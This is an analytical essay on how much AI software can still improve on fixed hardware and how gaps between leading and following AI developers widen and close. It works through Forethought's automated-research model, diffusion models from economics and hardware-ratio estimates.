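For only one OOM of improvement to remain, AI would have to learn almost as efficiently as a person by the time it took over AI research. That might happen if AI reached that point with much less training computation than Forethought assumes, because most of the improvement would then have come earlier.

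The top of the range is no more certain than the bottom. Forethought guesses that fundamentally better learning algorithms would add a factor of 3 to 30, but no known law rules out a factor of 3,000. Forethought concedes that this gain and the gain from escaping biological constraints could plausibly exceed its upper guesses. Computing has had improvements of this size before. The cost of a transistor fell by roughly 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though the first transistors were crude, whereas gains beyond the brain would start from something evolution had already refined. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 6 to 16 OOMs. Forethought treats every value in that range as equally likely and every value outside it as impossible, which is hard to justify when so many of the inputs are guesses.

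Another reason to expect large gains is that AI developers might discover how the brain learns so efficiently. The 10^24 operations a human brain performs in a lifetime are only about a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4. Anyone with a similarly efficient algorithm could therefore train an AI with human abilities on hardware that leading developers have had for years. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's efficiency, because it doesn't count the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. But the results of evolution have to fit in the genome, and the useful part would take up only a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes, though nobody knows what that information is.

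The brain is proof that the first few orders of magnitude of improvement are possible, but not the rest. A single discovery might deliver those first few all at once. The discoverer would gain an enormous lead, but followers with far less hardware could also train very capable AI once they learned of the algorithm. How long the discoverer could keep it secret would then matter more than exactly how much improvement is possible.

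Software progress since these estimates were made has barely changed them. In one version of its model, Forethought estimated 9 to 19 OOMs of headroom from August 2025 software, including 3 OOMs it added for improvements before AI research is fully automated. For leading models, the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected in September 2026 range from 2.5-fold progress a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for all AI software. At those rates, developers would have used up 0.5 to 1.3 OOMs in the sixteen months since August 2025. Cunningham and colleagues give no new range for headroom, but subtracting this progress from Forethought's range leaves about 8 to 18 OOMs, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

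### Did past gains depend on growing hardware?

In the convergence argument, headroom means the improvement available on fixed hardware. But nearly all the evidence about software progress comes from a period when hardware was growing very fast, with the computation used to train notable AI models rising about fourfold a year. If many software improvements worked only because of that growth, the historical record overstates how much software can improve without it.

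Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. One critic thinks this estimate is about ten times too high. They took a small modern model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed this by less than a factor of two. After adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better datasets, they could account for a total gain of only about 76 times at small scale.

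Comparing how different designs improve with size revealed the missing gains. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. The Transformer, which processes many words in parallel, then replaced it. In the smaller experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach the same accuracy. At a higher accuracy it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the scale of 2017's leading models gives about 77 times.

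The other major gain came from a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more data. An influential 2020 paper had recommended too little data, which the Chinchilla paper corrected in 2022. The error wasted almost no computation at the model sizes tested in 2020, but it wasted a lot in larger models.

Extending these trends to the leading models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues explain a total gain of 3,360 times:

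| Source of gain by 2023 | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 2.5 |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Improvements that work equally well at any size | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The two changes whose effects grow with scale make up 88% of the total improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. Software improved much less for someone who trained small models throughout. At 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver over ten years.

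The extrapolation is long, because the networks in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort with LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the difference.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, describes a separate study by a team at the University of Chicago. The team used published results and tests on a reduced version of GPT-2 to sort past improvements into those that help at any size and those that need a lot of computation. Three improvements that help at any size together made the small model about 3.5 times more efficient. The team classed the Transformer as dependent on scale and cited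 published gains of 10 to 50 times for it. This evidence is less direct than Gundlach's scaling experiments, and the comparison is uneven because the team measured the first figure and took the second from the literature, but it supports a similar conclusion.

Both studies concentrate on pretraining, but much of the progress since 2023 has come from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, though with higher running costs. These gains may depend either more or less on scale than the gains from pretraining did.

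### What this could do to headroom on fixed hardware

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to show how dependence on scale could cap progress. The usual assumption is that capability equals the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training computation, T. In their example, capability instead equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the developer gets more hardware.

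In such a world a follower could appear to catch up without having done so. Imagine a leader whose algorithms have reached 1,000 and a follower at 100:

| Training computation of each | Leader's capability | Follower's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The leader and the follower are equal on the smaller amount of hardware. When both get ten times more, the leader is ten times ahead, because it already had better algorithms that it couldn't use on the smaller amount.

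Hardware may limit developers' ability to discover improvements as well as to use them. An algorithm that helps only large models can look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that looked unimportant when researchers introduced it in 2019 but became valuable once models were large enough to run short of memory. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. This helps explain past progress, but it also weakens the case that progress would stop early, because a company whose hardware supply stopped growing could keep running experiments of that size.

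Another reason not to cut the headroom estimates too sharply is that the hardware in a software explosion would be fixed at a very high level, perhaps enough for training runs of 10^28 operations. Algorithms that only help once training runs reach 10^26 operations would therefore be usable. The developer would miss only the improvements that need more computation than it already has.

Researchers may also have found so many algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computing power stopped growing, researchers would turn to getting more out of what they had, as academic laboratories already do. DeepSeek's experience partly supports this. Under American export controls, it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's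 most important improvements also work best at large scale, so a shortage of chips did not lead it to a wholly different kind of software.

The brain comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because a person learns on hardware that barely grows. Forethought accounts for fixed hardware in its estimate of r. Image-recognition software seems to double in efficiency every 9 months by one measure, but every 16 months when researchers hold the level of performance constant, so Forethought reduced r from 3 to 1.7. It did not make a similar reduction to its estimates of headroom. That is defensible for the 2 to 6 OOMs up to human learning efficiency, which the brain shows is possible, but less so for the guesses beyond that, because some of those gains might need far more computation than a developer with fixed hardware would have.

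Because some improvements help more at larger scale, a follower with less hardware can adopt all of the leader's improvements and still fall further behind. Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grew by about 63% a year as computation grew 4.1-fold a year, or roughly 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. Suppose one developer has ten times the hardware of another. If both use LSTMs, they are 10 times apart, measured by the computation an LSTM would need to match each of them. If both switch to the same Transformer, they are about 22 times apart by the same measure.

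## How does a ceiling change the gap between leader and follower?

A ceiling eventually closes the software gap between a leader and any follower that keeps improving. Before then, the gap might stay modest for years, or it might become enormous and disappear within months. Simple mathematics can explain which happens. The worked figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and don't come from any published model.

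Let s(t) be the leader's software at time t, measured in OOMs above its level when AI takes over the research, and let H be the headroom at that moment. The follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed lag L, so the gap is s(t) − s(t − L), as before. (This ignores the slower progress before AI took over, which would add a small gap at the start.)

The gap can never exceed the headroom H, because the leader can't rise above the ceiling and the follower never falls below the starting level. It also can't exceed the leader's top speed multiplied by the lag. A leader that never gains more than 4 OOMs a year can't get more than 2 OOMs ahead of a follower six months behind, however much headroom there is.

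The headroom and the lag also determine the leader's total advantage. The leader has each OOM of improvement for exactly L years before the follower gets it, so the gap added up over time is H × L. With 6 OOMs of headroom and a six-month lag, the total is 3 OOM-years. That could mean a gap of 1 OOM for three years or 6 OOMs for six months, depending on how the leader's pace changes.

Six months is a reasonable lag to assume. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This is a lag in overall capability, so it reflects differences in hardware as well as software.

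### A small gap for years, or a huge one for months

Suppose the leader starts at a speed of g OOMs a year and slows down steadily as it uses up the headroom:

ds/dt = g(1 − s/H)

The solution is s = H(1 − e^(−gt/H)). When the follower starts, L years after the leader, the gap is H(1 − e^(−gL/H)). From then on it shrinks by the same percentage every year.

Extra headroom makes the gap between leader and follower last much longer but only slightly larger in OOMs. With a starting speed of 4 OOMs a year, a lag of half a year and 6 OOMs of headroom, the bottom of Forethought's range, the gap is 1.7 OOMs (a factor of 50) when the follower starts and takes 2.6 years to fall to a factor of two. With 16 OOMs of headroom, the top of the range, the gap starts at 1.9 OOMs (a factor of 76) and takes 7.3 years to fall to a factor of two.

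Software progress of 4 OOMs a year would be far faster than anything on record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or 0.8 OOMs. Its estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a six-month lag corresponds to a difference of only about 2.4 times in the computation needed. Reaching 4 OOMs a year would take a tenfold improvement from every three-month training run.

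The leader might also speed up before it slows down. In that case s could follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

ds/dt = ks(1 − s/H)

Here k sets how sharply progress accelerates. The gap peaks at H × tanh(kL/4), shortly after the leader passes the halfway point. (The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.) With k = 4 a year and the same six-month lag, tanh(0.5) is 0.46, so the gap peaks at 46% of the headroom. The leader has then covered 73% of the headroom and the follower 27%.

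Raising the headroom from 6 to 16 OOMs makes the peak gap much larger but hardly makes the gap last any longer. With 6 OOMs of headroom, the gap peaks at 2.8 OOMs, a factor of about 600, and falls to a factor of two about 11 months later. With 16 OOMs, it peaks at 7.4 OOMs, a factor of 25 million, and falls to a factor of two about 14 months later.

The results differ because steady slowing keeps the leader's top speed at 4 OOMs a year whatever the headroom, while the logistic curve keeps the duration of the climb about the same. On the logistic curve, the leader must therefore move faster when there is further to go. Its top speed is kH/4, which is 6 OOMs a year in the smaller case and 16 in the larger. If training runs still took about three months, 16 OOMs a year would require each generation to be ten thousand times better than the last, which seems unlikely unless training also became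 much quicker.

The next table adds two cases. In the first, the leader follows a logistic curve whose top speed is limited to 4 OOMs a year. In the second, the leader moves at exactly that speed until it hits the ceiling. The second case is close to what happens if efficiency itself, rather than its OOMs, follows a logistic curve, as in Ord's equation discussed earlier.

| Leader's progress | Peak gap, H = 6 | Years until a factor of two, H = 6 | Peak gap, H = 16 | Years until a factor of two, H = 16 |
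|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows steadily from 4 OOMs a year | 1.7 OOMs | 2.6 | 1.9 OOMs | 7.3 |
| Constant 4 OOMs a year, then stops | 2.0 OOMs | 1.4 | 2.0 OOMs | 3.9 |
| Speeds up, then slows; top speed 4 OOMs a year | 1.9 OOMs | 1.2 | 2.0 OOMs | 3.2 |
| Speeds up, then slows; k = 4 a year | 2.8 OOMs | 0.9 | 7.4 OOMs | 1.2 |

(The years count from when the gap first reaches its peak.)

The gap can reach a factor of millions only if there is a lot of headroom and the leader crosses most of it within a period not much longer than the lag. If something such as the length of a training run limits the leader's speed, a follower six months behind never trails by more than a factor of about a hundred, though it may trail by that much for years.

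Ord's picture of an intelligence explosion combines several of these shapes. Progress accelerates as AI replaces human researchers, continues for a while at a fast but constant growth rate, and finally levels off. With a fixed lag, the gap would widen in the first phase, stay the same in the second and close in the third, so an outsider who saw the gap stop growing could not conclude that the leader was near the ceiling.

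Longer lags matter most when progress is explosive. On the logistic curve with k = 4, a follower one year behind faces a peak gap of 4.6 OOMs with 6 OOMs of headroom, and 12.2 with 16. For a follower two years behind, the peaks are 5.8 and 15.4 OOMs, nearly all the headroom. Under steady slowing with 6 OOMs of headroom, doubling the lag from six months to a year raises the gap from 1.7 to 2.9 OOMs, and the gap takes about ten months longer to close.

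### Followers who learn faster when they are further behind

A fixed lag is a crude description of how followers learn. Nelson and Phelps (1966) also began by assuming a fixed lag in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner because these farmers could understand the technical literature and tell promising ideas from bad ones. Less educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether a technique worked for their neighbours. In the paper's first model, education therefore shortens the lag between a technique's invention and its use.

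They weren't satisfied with this, because it implies that people take just as long to adopt new techniques when there is a lot to gain from them as when there is little. In their second model, the follower's progress depends on how much there is left to learn. If T is the best available technology, F is the follower's and φ is the follower's absorption rate, then

dF/dt = φ(T − F)

Both T and F are levels here, not OOMs. Nelson and Phelps had in mind a general stock of knowledge, but T can equally stand for the leader's software. If T grows at a steady rate λ, the follower ends up growing at the same rate. When it is far behind, it grows faster than the leader and the gap narrows, and when it is close behind, it grows more slowly and the gap widens. The two rates match when λF = φ(T − F), so the steady gap, as a proportion of the follower's level, is

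(T − F)/F = λ/φ

The gap is the leader's growth rate, λ, divided by the follower's absorption rate. If the leader stops growing, λ is zero and the gap closes for any follower that absorbs anything.

With an absorption rate of 2 a year, the follower lags by about six months when the leader is growing slowly, so this case is comparable with the earlier examples. If the leader improves by 4 OOMs a year (λ = 9.2), its software is 5.6 times as good as the follower's, whereas with a fixed six-month lag it would be 100 times as good. The lag in this model shrinks as the leader speeds up, and at this rate it is just over two months. If the leader then stopped, the follower would reach half the leader's level within three months.

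The model probably makes AI followers catch up too quickly, because it sets a follower's growth rate in proportion to its gap, with no upper limit. A developer 100 times behind, with an absorption rate of 2, would double its software about every 31 hours. No developer could do that if each improvement had to wait for a training run.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, studied a version in which copying is harder for followers who are a long way behind. The follower's growth rate is

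g_F + φ(1 − F/T)

where g_F is its growth from its own innovations. However far behind it is, copying can't add more than φ to its growth rate. If the leader grows faster than g_F + φ, the follower falls further and further behind, and the ratio of its technology to the leader's approaches zero.

Benhabib and Spiegel fitted both versions to the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the one in which distant followers can be left behind. Their estimates implied that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, though Benhabib and Spiegel say that this is not a formal test of the model. By 1995 only four countries were below the threshold, which had risen slightly to 1.95 years.

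Countries are a distant analogy for AI developers, but one of the explanations applies to both. A country may be unable to use the leader's methods if its mix of labour and capital is too different. Similarly, an AI developer with few chips gains little from algorithms that only work well at large scale.

Even in this more pessimistic model, a ceiling brings the follower back. A follower with an absorption rate of 2 and no innovations of its own can't keep up with a leader whose growth rate is 9.2. Once the leader's growth rate falls below 2, the follower starts to gain on it or settles at a constant ratio, and when the leader stops, the follower converges on it completely. The time this takes varies enormously between the models:

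| Follower's position when the leader stops | Years to reach half the leader's level, Nelson and Phelps | Years to reach half the leader's level, Benhabib and Spiegel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times behind | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| A million times behind | 0.3 | 6.9 |

It is therefore much safer to claim that the gap closes than to say how quickly. Secrecy would lower the absorption rate and lengthen all of these times, but a follower whose own AI did useful research would need to copy less.

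### Equal software still leaves a hardware gap

Two developers with identical software still differ in effective compute by the ratio of their hardware, and a software ceiling does not reduce that ratio.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7, or 0.9 OOMs. The ratios between leading American companies are smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

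| Pair | Hardware ratio | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | about 7 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI and xAI | about 2.6 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | at most 1.7 | at most 0.2 |

All of these are smaller than the peak software gaps in the worked examples, but they don't shrink on their own. Companies can change the gaps between them quickly by spending money. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

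The national ratio may be harder to change. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could be around 1% by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips. The ratio between the two leading projects could be different, though. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That total would then be about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI had. A Chinese project that took over every AI chip in the country could therefore have roughly matched OpenAI's hardware then, but would have left none for anyone else in China.

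The same software might also be worth more to a developer with more chips, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues implied. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the past progress of leading models to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training computation, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic improvements that developers shared. If that is right, a ceiling on software would leave in place most of what has separated leading models from the rest.

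### Does a hardware lead lose its value?

A permanent hardware gap matters less if extra computation brings smaller and smaller benefits. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the benefits will shrink in this way. They expect "meek" models, which are trained or run on a small budget, to approach the performance of the best models even if the leading companies' budgets keep growing exponentially.

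Their argument starts from a standard formula for how a language model's prediction loss falls as training computation C increases:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of computation can remove. The rest shrinks as C grows, but halving it takes about 90 times as much computation.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending by a factor of 3.57 every year. Both benefit from chips that give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year without any increase in its budget, while the large developer's grows fourteenfold. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following:

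| Year | Large developer's spending as a multiple of the small one's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then declines, even though the spending ratio keeps growing. By year 20 the large developer would be spending about $110 trillion on a training run, roughly the world's annual economic output, for almost no advantage in predicting text. By the formula from Gundlach and colleagues, an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) at the peak, and about 220 in year 20, to tell with 95% reliability which model was better.

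The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. Replacing 0.155 with 0.057, the value from an influential 2020 study, puts the peak at about ten years.

The small developer catches up in this model because algorithms that everyone can use keep improving. That improvement would stop at a software ceiling. If the factor of 2.8 is removed from the start and nothing else changes, the difference in loss peaks after about eight years instead of three and is more than twice as high at its peak. A software ceiling would therefore help a follower match the leader's software, but the follower would take longer to overcome a hardware disadvantage. The hardware gap would still close eventually in this model, because chips would keep getting cheaper.

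People who only want to use AI do better than rival developers. The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, and a user who can run a model ten times larger gets the equivalent of about a hundred times as much training computation. Gundlach and colleagues find that the best models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens have come much closer to the best models overall. When they compare models by size instead, the gap looks constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. Being able to run a nearly leading model also doesn't give a rival developer the means to train the next one.

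Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge two important weaknesses in the argument. First, it treats AI as learning to imitate a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning and AI-generated data let models learn things that aren't in that text. Second, it assumes that small differences in loss don't matter. In a contest, one side can look for situations the other has not mastered, so a tiny average difference might decide who wins.

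### It depends on what one measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three people who wrote the earlier paper, revised the argument a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They conclude that meek models catch up on some measures of capability and never on others. They call a measure "meek" if the gap on it eventually vanishes even when one developer's computation grows exponentially faster than the other's, and "mighty" if the gap persists.

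They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. A test score can't exceed 100%, so if both developers' scores keep rising, both must level off, and if computation grows exponentially, they level off at the same value. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, provided its growth is reasonably regular. This is very slow growth, since going from 10^20 to 10^40 operations doubles the logarithm but adds only a constant to the logarithm of the logarithm.

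The same progress can be small on one measure and large on another. Suppose an AI must get every step of a long task right, and the leader's error rate per step is half the follower's. The table shows how many steps each can complete with a 50% chance of success, before and after both reduce their error rates by 90%.

| | Leader's errors per step | Follower's errors per step | Steps the leader completes | Steps the follower completes |
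|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5% | 1% | 138 | 69 |
| After | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1,386 | 693 |

The difference in error rates shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, but the difference in task length grows from 69 steps to 693. Which model they had would hardly matter to someone who uses AI for short tasks and checks each result, but it would matter more than before to someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project.

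In chess, for example, engines with more computation can keep beating engines with less, perhaps indefinitely. But a cheap smartphone can now defeat the world champion, so the extra computation is worthless to anyone who only wants to beat humans.

In AI, a follower with less hardware will therefore probably catch up first on abilities that matter only up to some threshold. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that these may include some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps in making a weapon. Abilities that keep gaining value however much they improve, or that depend on outdoing an opponent, would favour whoever has the most chips. Export controls would delay a rival on the first kind of ability and could keep it behind permanently on the second.

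The theorems assume that the ratio between the developers' computation keeps growing. If software reached a ceiling and the hardware ratio stayed at 7, the leader's advantage would be more limited. The exponent from the loss formula implies that the follower would make about 36% more avoidable errors, and the leader could complete tasks about 36% longer. Those percentages would stay the same however much hardware both sides added, though the number of errors would fall. The ratio between companies could plausibly stay steady, because the largest ones can't grow faster than the chip industry for long. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together had a fifth of the world's AI computing power and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would be using about 80% of it within five years.

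Fogelson and colleagues assume that all developers share improvements in algorithms, but they concede that secrecy could slow the followers substantially. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the computation developers need to reach the same capability differs by as much as 61 times, which suggests that some know a good deal that others don't. Even on meek measures, the gap normally widens before it narrows, so a follower could fall further behind for years before catching up.

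Some contests also reward only the winner, such as bidding for a government contract that goes to whichever model scores best. The developer with more hardware could win every such contest even as its margin shrank towards zero. But if luck played any part in the results, the follower would win nearly half of them once the two models were almost equal.

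## What do models of automated AI research imply for a follower some months behind?

The examples so far calculate the gap from an assumed curve for the leader's progress. Models of automated research are attempts to derive that curve from how research works. Most of them include only one developer, so we have to work out what they imply for a follower.

### Forethought's model

In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The later Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden, which estimated headroom at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, also models how fast progress would then be. The model starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company's computing power is fixed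 from then on, and that nobody pauses for safety checks or to understand what the AI has done.

The model has three equations, given here in slightly different letters:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = kS

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and a, b, c and k are constants. The first equation is Jones's model of innovation again. In the second, research needs both labour and experiments, and α measures how much labour matters. In the third, better software supplies more labour, which feeds back into research. An improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI counts as one doubling of software, even if it makes each copy cleverer instead.

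Together the equations give a rule for how long each doubling takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p = λα and r = λα/β. The returns to research, r, now include α because adding labour doesn't add chips. At the median values, p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. If r is 0.4, each takes 37% longer, and if r is 3.6, each takes 14% less time.

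The model described so far has no ceiling. Davidson and Houlden add one by subtracting the same amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. They say this pattern is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative.

They then run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
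| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimated speed-up from a sudden 900-fold increase in a company's research labour is only eightfold, partly because the extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, for a total of 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers were 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

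The estimate of r is less certain. It starts from 1.4, measured in computer vision, and doubles to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable. It rises to 4 to account for improvements made after training, then falls in three steps to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and worsening returns. Without the doubling, the other adjustments would leave r below 1, and progress would slow from the start.

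Forethought reports the results as years of progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both hardware and software:

| Progress | Share of runs that achieve it within one year | Share of runs that achieve it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years' worth of progress is three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden would trust these percentages to one significant figure at most.

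### Reading the results as gaps

If the lag is fixed, the largest gap a follower one year behind faces is the progress the leader makes in its fastest one-year period. In 57% of the runs, that follower would at some point trail by at least a factor of a thousand, and in 18% by at least a factor of ten billion. For a follower four months behind, the shares are 41% and 12%. The shares for a follower six months behind must fall in between.

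On this reading, it is about as likely as not that a six-month lag turns into a thousandfold gap. An enormous gap is possible but much less likely. (Davidson and Houlden don't model a race, so this and the calculations below apply their equations in a way that they did not.)

The results vary so much mainly because of r. Since r falls in proportion to the headroom used, it reaches 1, and acceleration ends, after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the headroom:

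| Starting r | Headroom used when acceleration ends | Top speed compared with starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.3 times |
| 2.4 | 58% | 55 times |
| 3.6 | 72% | 820 times |

The top speeds assume 11 orders of magnitude of headroom and the median value of p. If r starts below 1, as it does in about 40% of runs, progress never accelerates after the initial speed-up. Even at the median, the feedback loop adds only about 30% to the leader's speed. Nearly all of the leader's extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump.

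Tracing a race through time also requires knowing how many doublings make up an OOM. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling four times a year and supplies half of all AI progress, so a year's worth of progress, or one OOM, takes eight doublings. A footnote in the paper converts the headroom at only four doublings a year, but that would put the ceiling at most 64 doublings away, too few for the runs that achieve ten years' worth of progress, which takes 80.

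With eight doublings per OOM and an eightfold initial speed-up, the leader starts at 4 OOMs a year. A follower that repeats its path six months later would fare as follows:

| Starting r | Headroom | Largest gap | Years from then until the gap is a factor of two | Headroom the leader has used by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOM | 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 16 OOMs | 1.0 OOM | 0.9 | 10% |
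| 1.2 | 6 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs | 1.3 | 65% |
| 1.2 | 16 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs | 2.3 | 50% |
| 2.4 | 6 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs | 0.4 | 95% |
| 2.4 | 16 OOMs | 14.3 OOMs | 0.5 | 91% |

(With four doublings per OOM, the gaps for an r of 1.2 would be about 3.5 and 4.6 OOMs.)

Unless r is high, the follower almost catches up while the leader is still far below the ceiling. With an r of 1.2 and 16 OOMs of headroom, the two are within a factor of two when the leader has covered only half the distance. By then, diminishing returns have slowed the leader so much that it makes little progress in six months. Convergence therefore depends less on where the ceiling is, but it is also less secure, because a leader that found a way to raise its returns would still have 8 OOMs in which to pull away again.

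If r is high, the follower falls behind by nearly the whole headroom, but only for some months. With an r of 2.4 and 16 orders of magnitude of headroom, the leader crosses the middle 60% of that headroom in about ten days, which is hard to believe.

### Which input matters most

With every input at its median, the largest gap for a follower six months behind is about 2.5 OOMs. Changing one input at a time gives these gaps:

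| Input | Low value | Gap | High value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.4 | 0.7 OOMs | 3.6 | 10.8 OOMs |
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 0.7 OOMs | 32 | 5.7 OOMs |
| Lag | 3 months | 1.3 OOMs | 12 months | 4.4 OOMs |
| p | 0.15 | 2.2 OOMs | 0.6 | 3.0 OOMs |
| Headroom | 6 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs | 16 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |

The returns to research, r, affect the gap most, followed by the initial speed-up. Doubling the speed-up has the same effect as doubling the lag, since a leader moving twice as fast gains as much in six months as it otherwise would in a year. Headroom makes little difference at the median r, because the leader slows down long before reaching the ceiling, but it matters a great deal once r is well above 1. At an r of 2.4, the gap is 5.5 OOMs with a near ceiling and 14.3 with a far one.

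The way r falls may matter as much as where it starts. If r stayed at 1.2 until progress stopped abruptly at a ceiling 11 OOMs up, the leader would reach the ceiling in a little over ten months, and the largest gap would be 9.2 OOMs instead of 2.5. The gap would close completely within another six months. Nobody has data on how returns change near a software ceiling, so the model's modest median gap rests partly on a convenient assumption about how r falls.

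Assuming a fixed lag also understates how far behind a follower with fewer chips would fall. Suppose the follower has a seventh of the leader's hardware, roughly China's position relative to the United States. At the median values, less computing power for experiments makes its research about 1.8 times slower at any given level of software. If it can also run only a seventh as many AI researchers, its research is 3.2 times slower. The lag would then keep growing as software improved, and the follower would need years longer to close the gap.

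### A limit on the speed of each generation

Forethought tested a version of its model in which new AI has to be retrained from scratch, so each time the pace of progress doubles, training must take half as long. This hardly changed the results. At least three years' worth of progress happened in one year in 57% of simulations in one version and 56% in the other. But the modified model still lets training times shrink indefinitely. If progress sped up 55-fold, a company whose training runs had taken three months would have to finish one in less than two days.

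Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of each self-improvement cycle can shrink towards zero. In Ord's picture of an explosion, growth would be fast but constant once cycles reached their minimum length. Ord says self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, but doesn't estimate how high the ceiling is.

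A speed limit would rule out the most extreme gaps in Forethought's model. Suppose no generation of AI could take less than a month or improve on the last by more than a factor of ten. The leader could then gain at most one OOM a month, so a follower six months behind could never trail by more than 6 OOMs, even with 16 OOMs of headroom and an r of 2.4. But the leader would need at least 16 months to reach the ceiling, so a large gap would last longer than without the limit.

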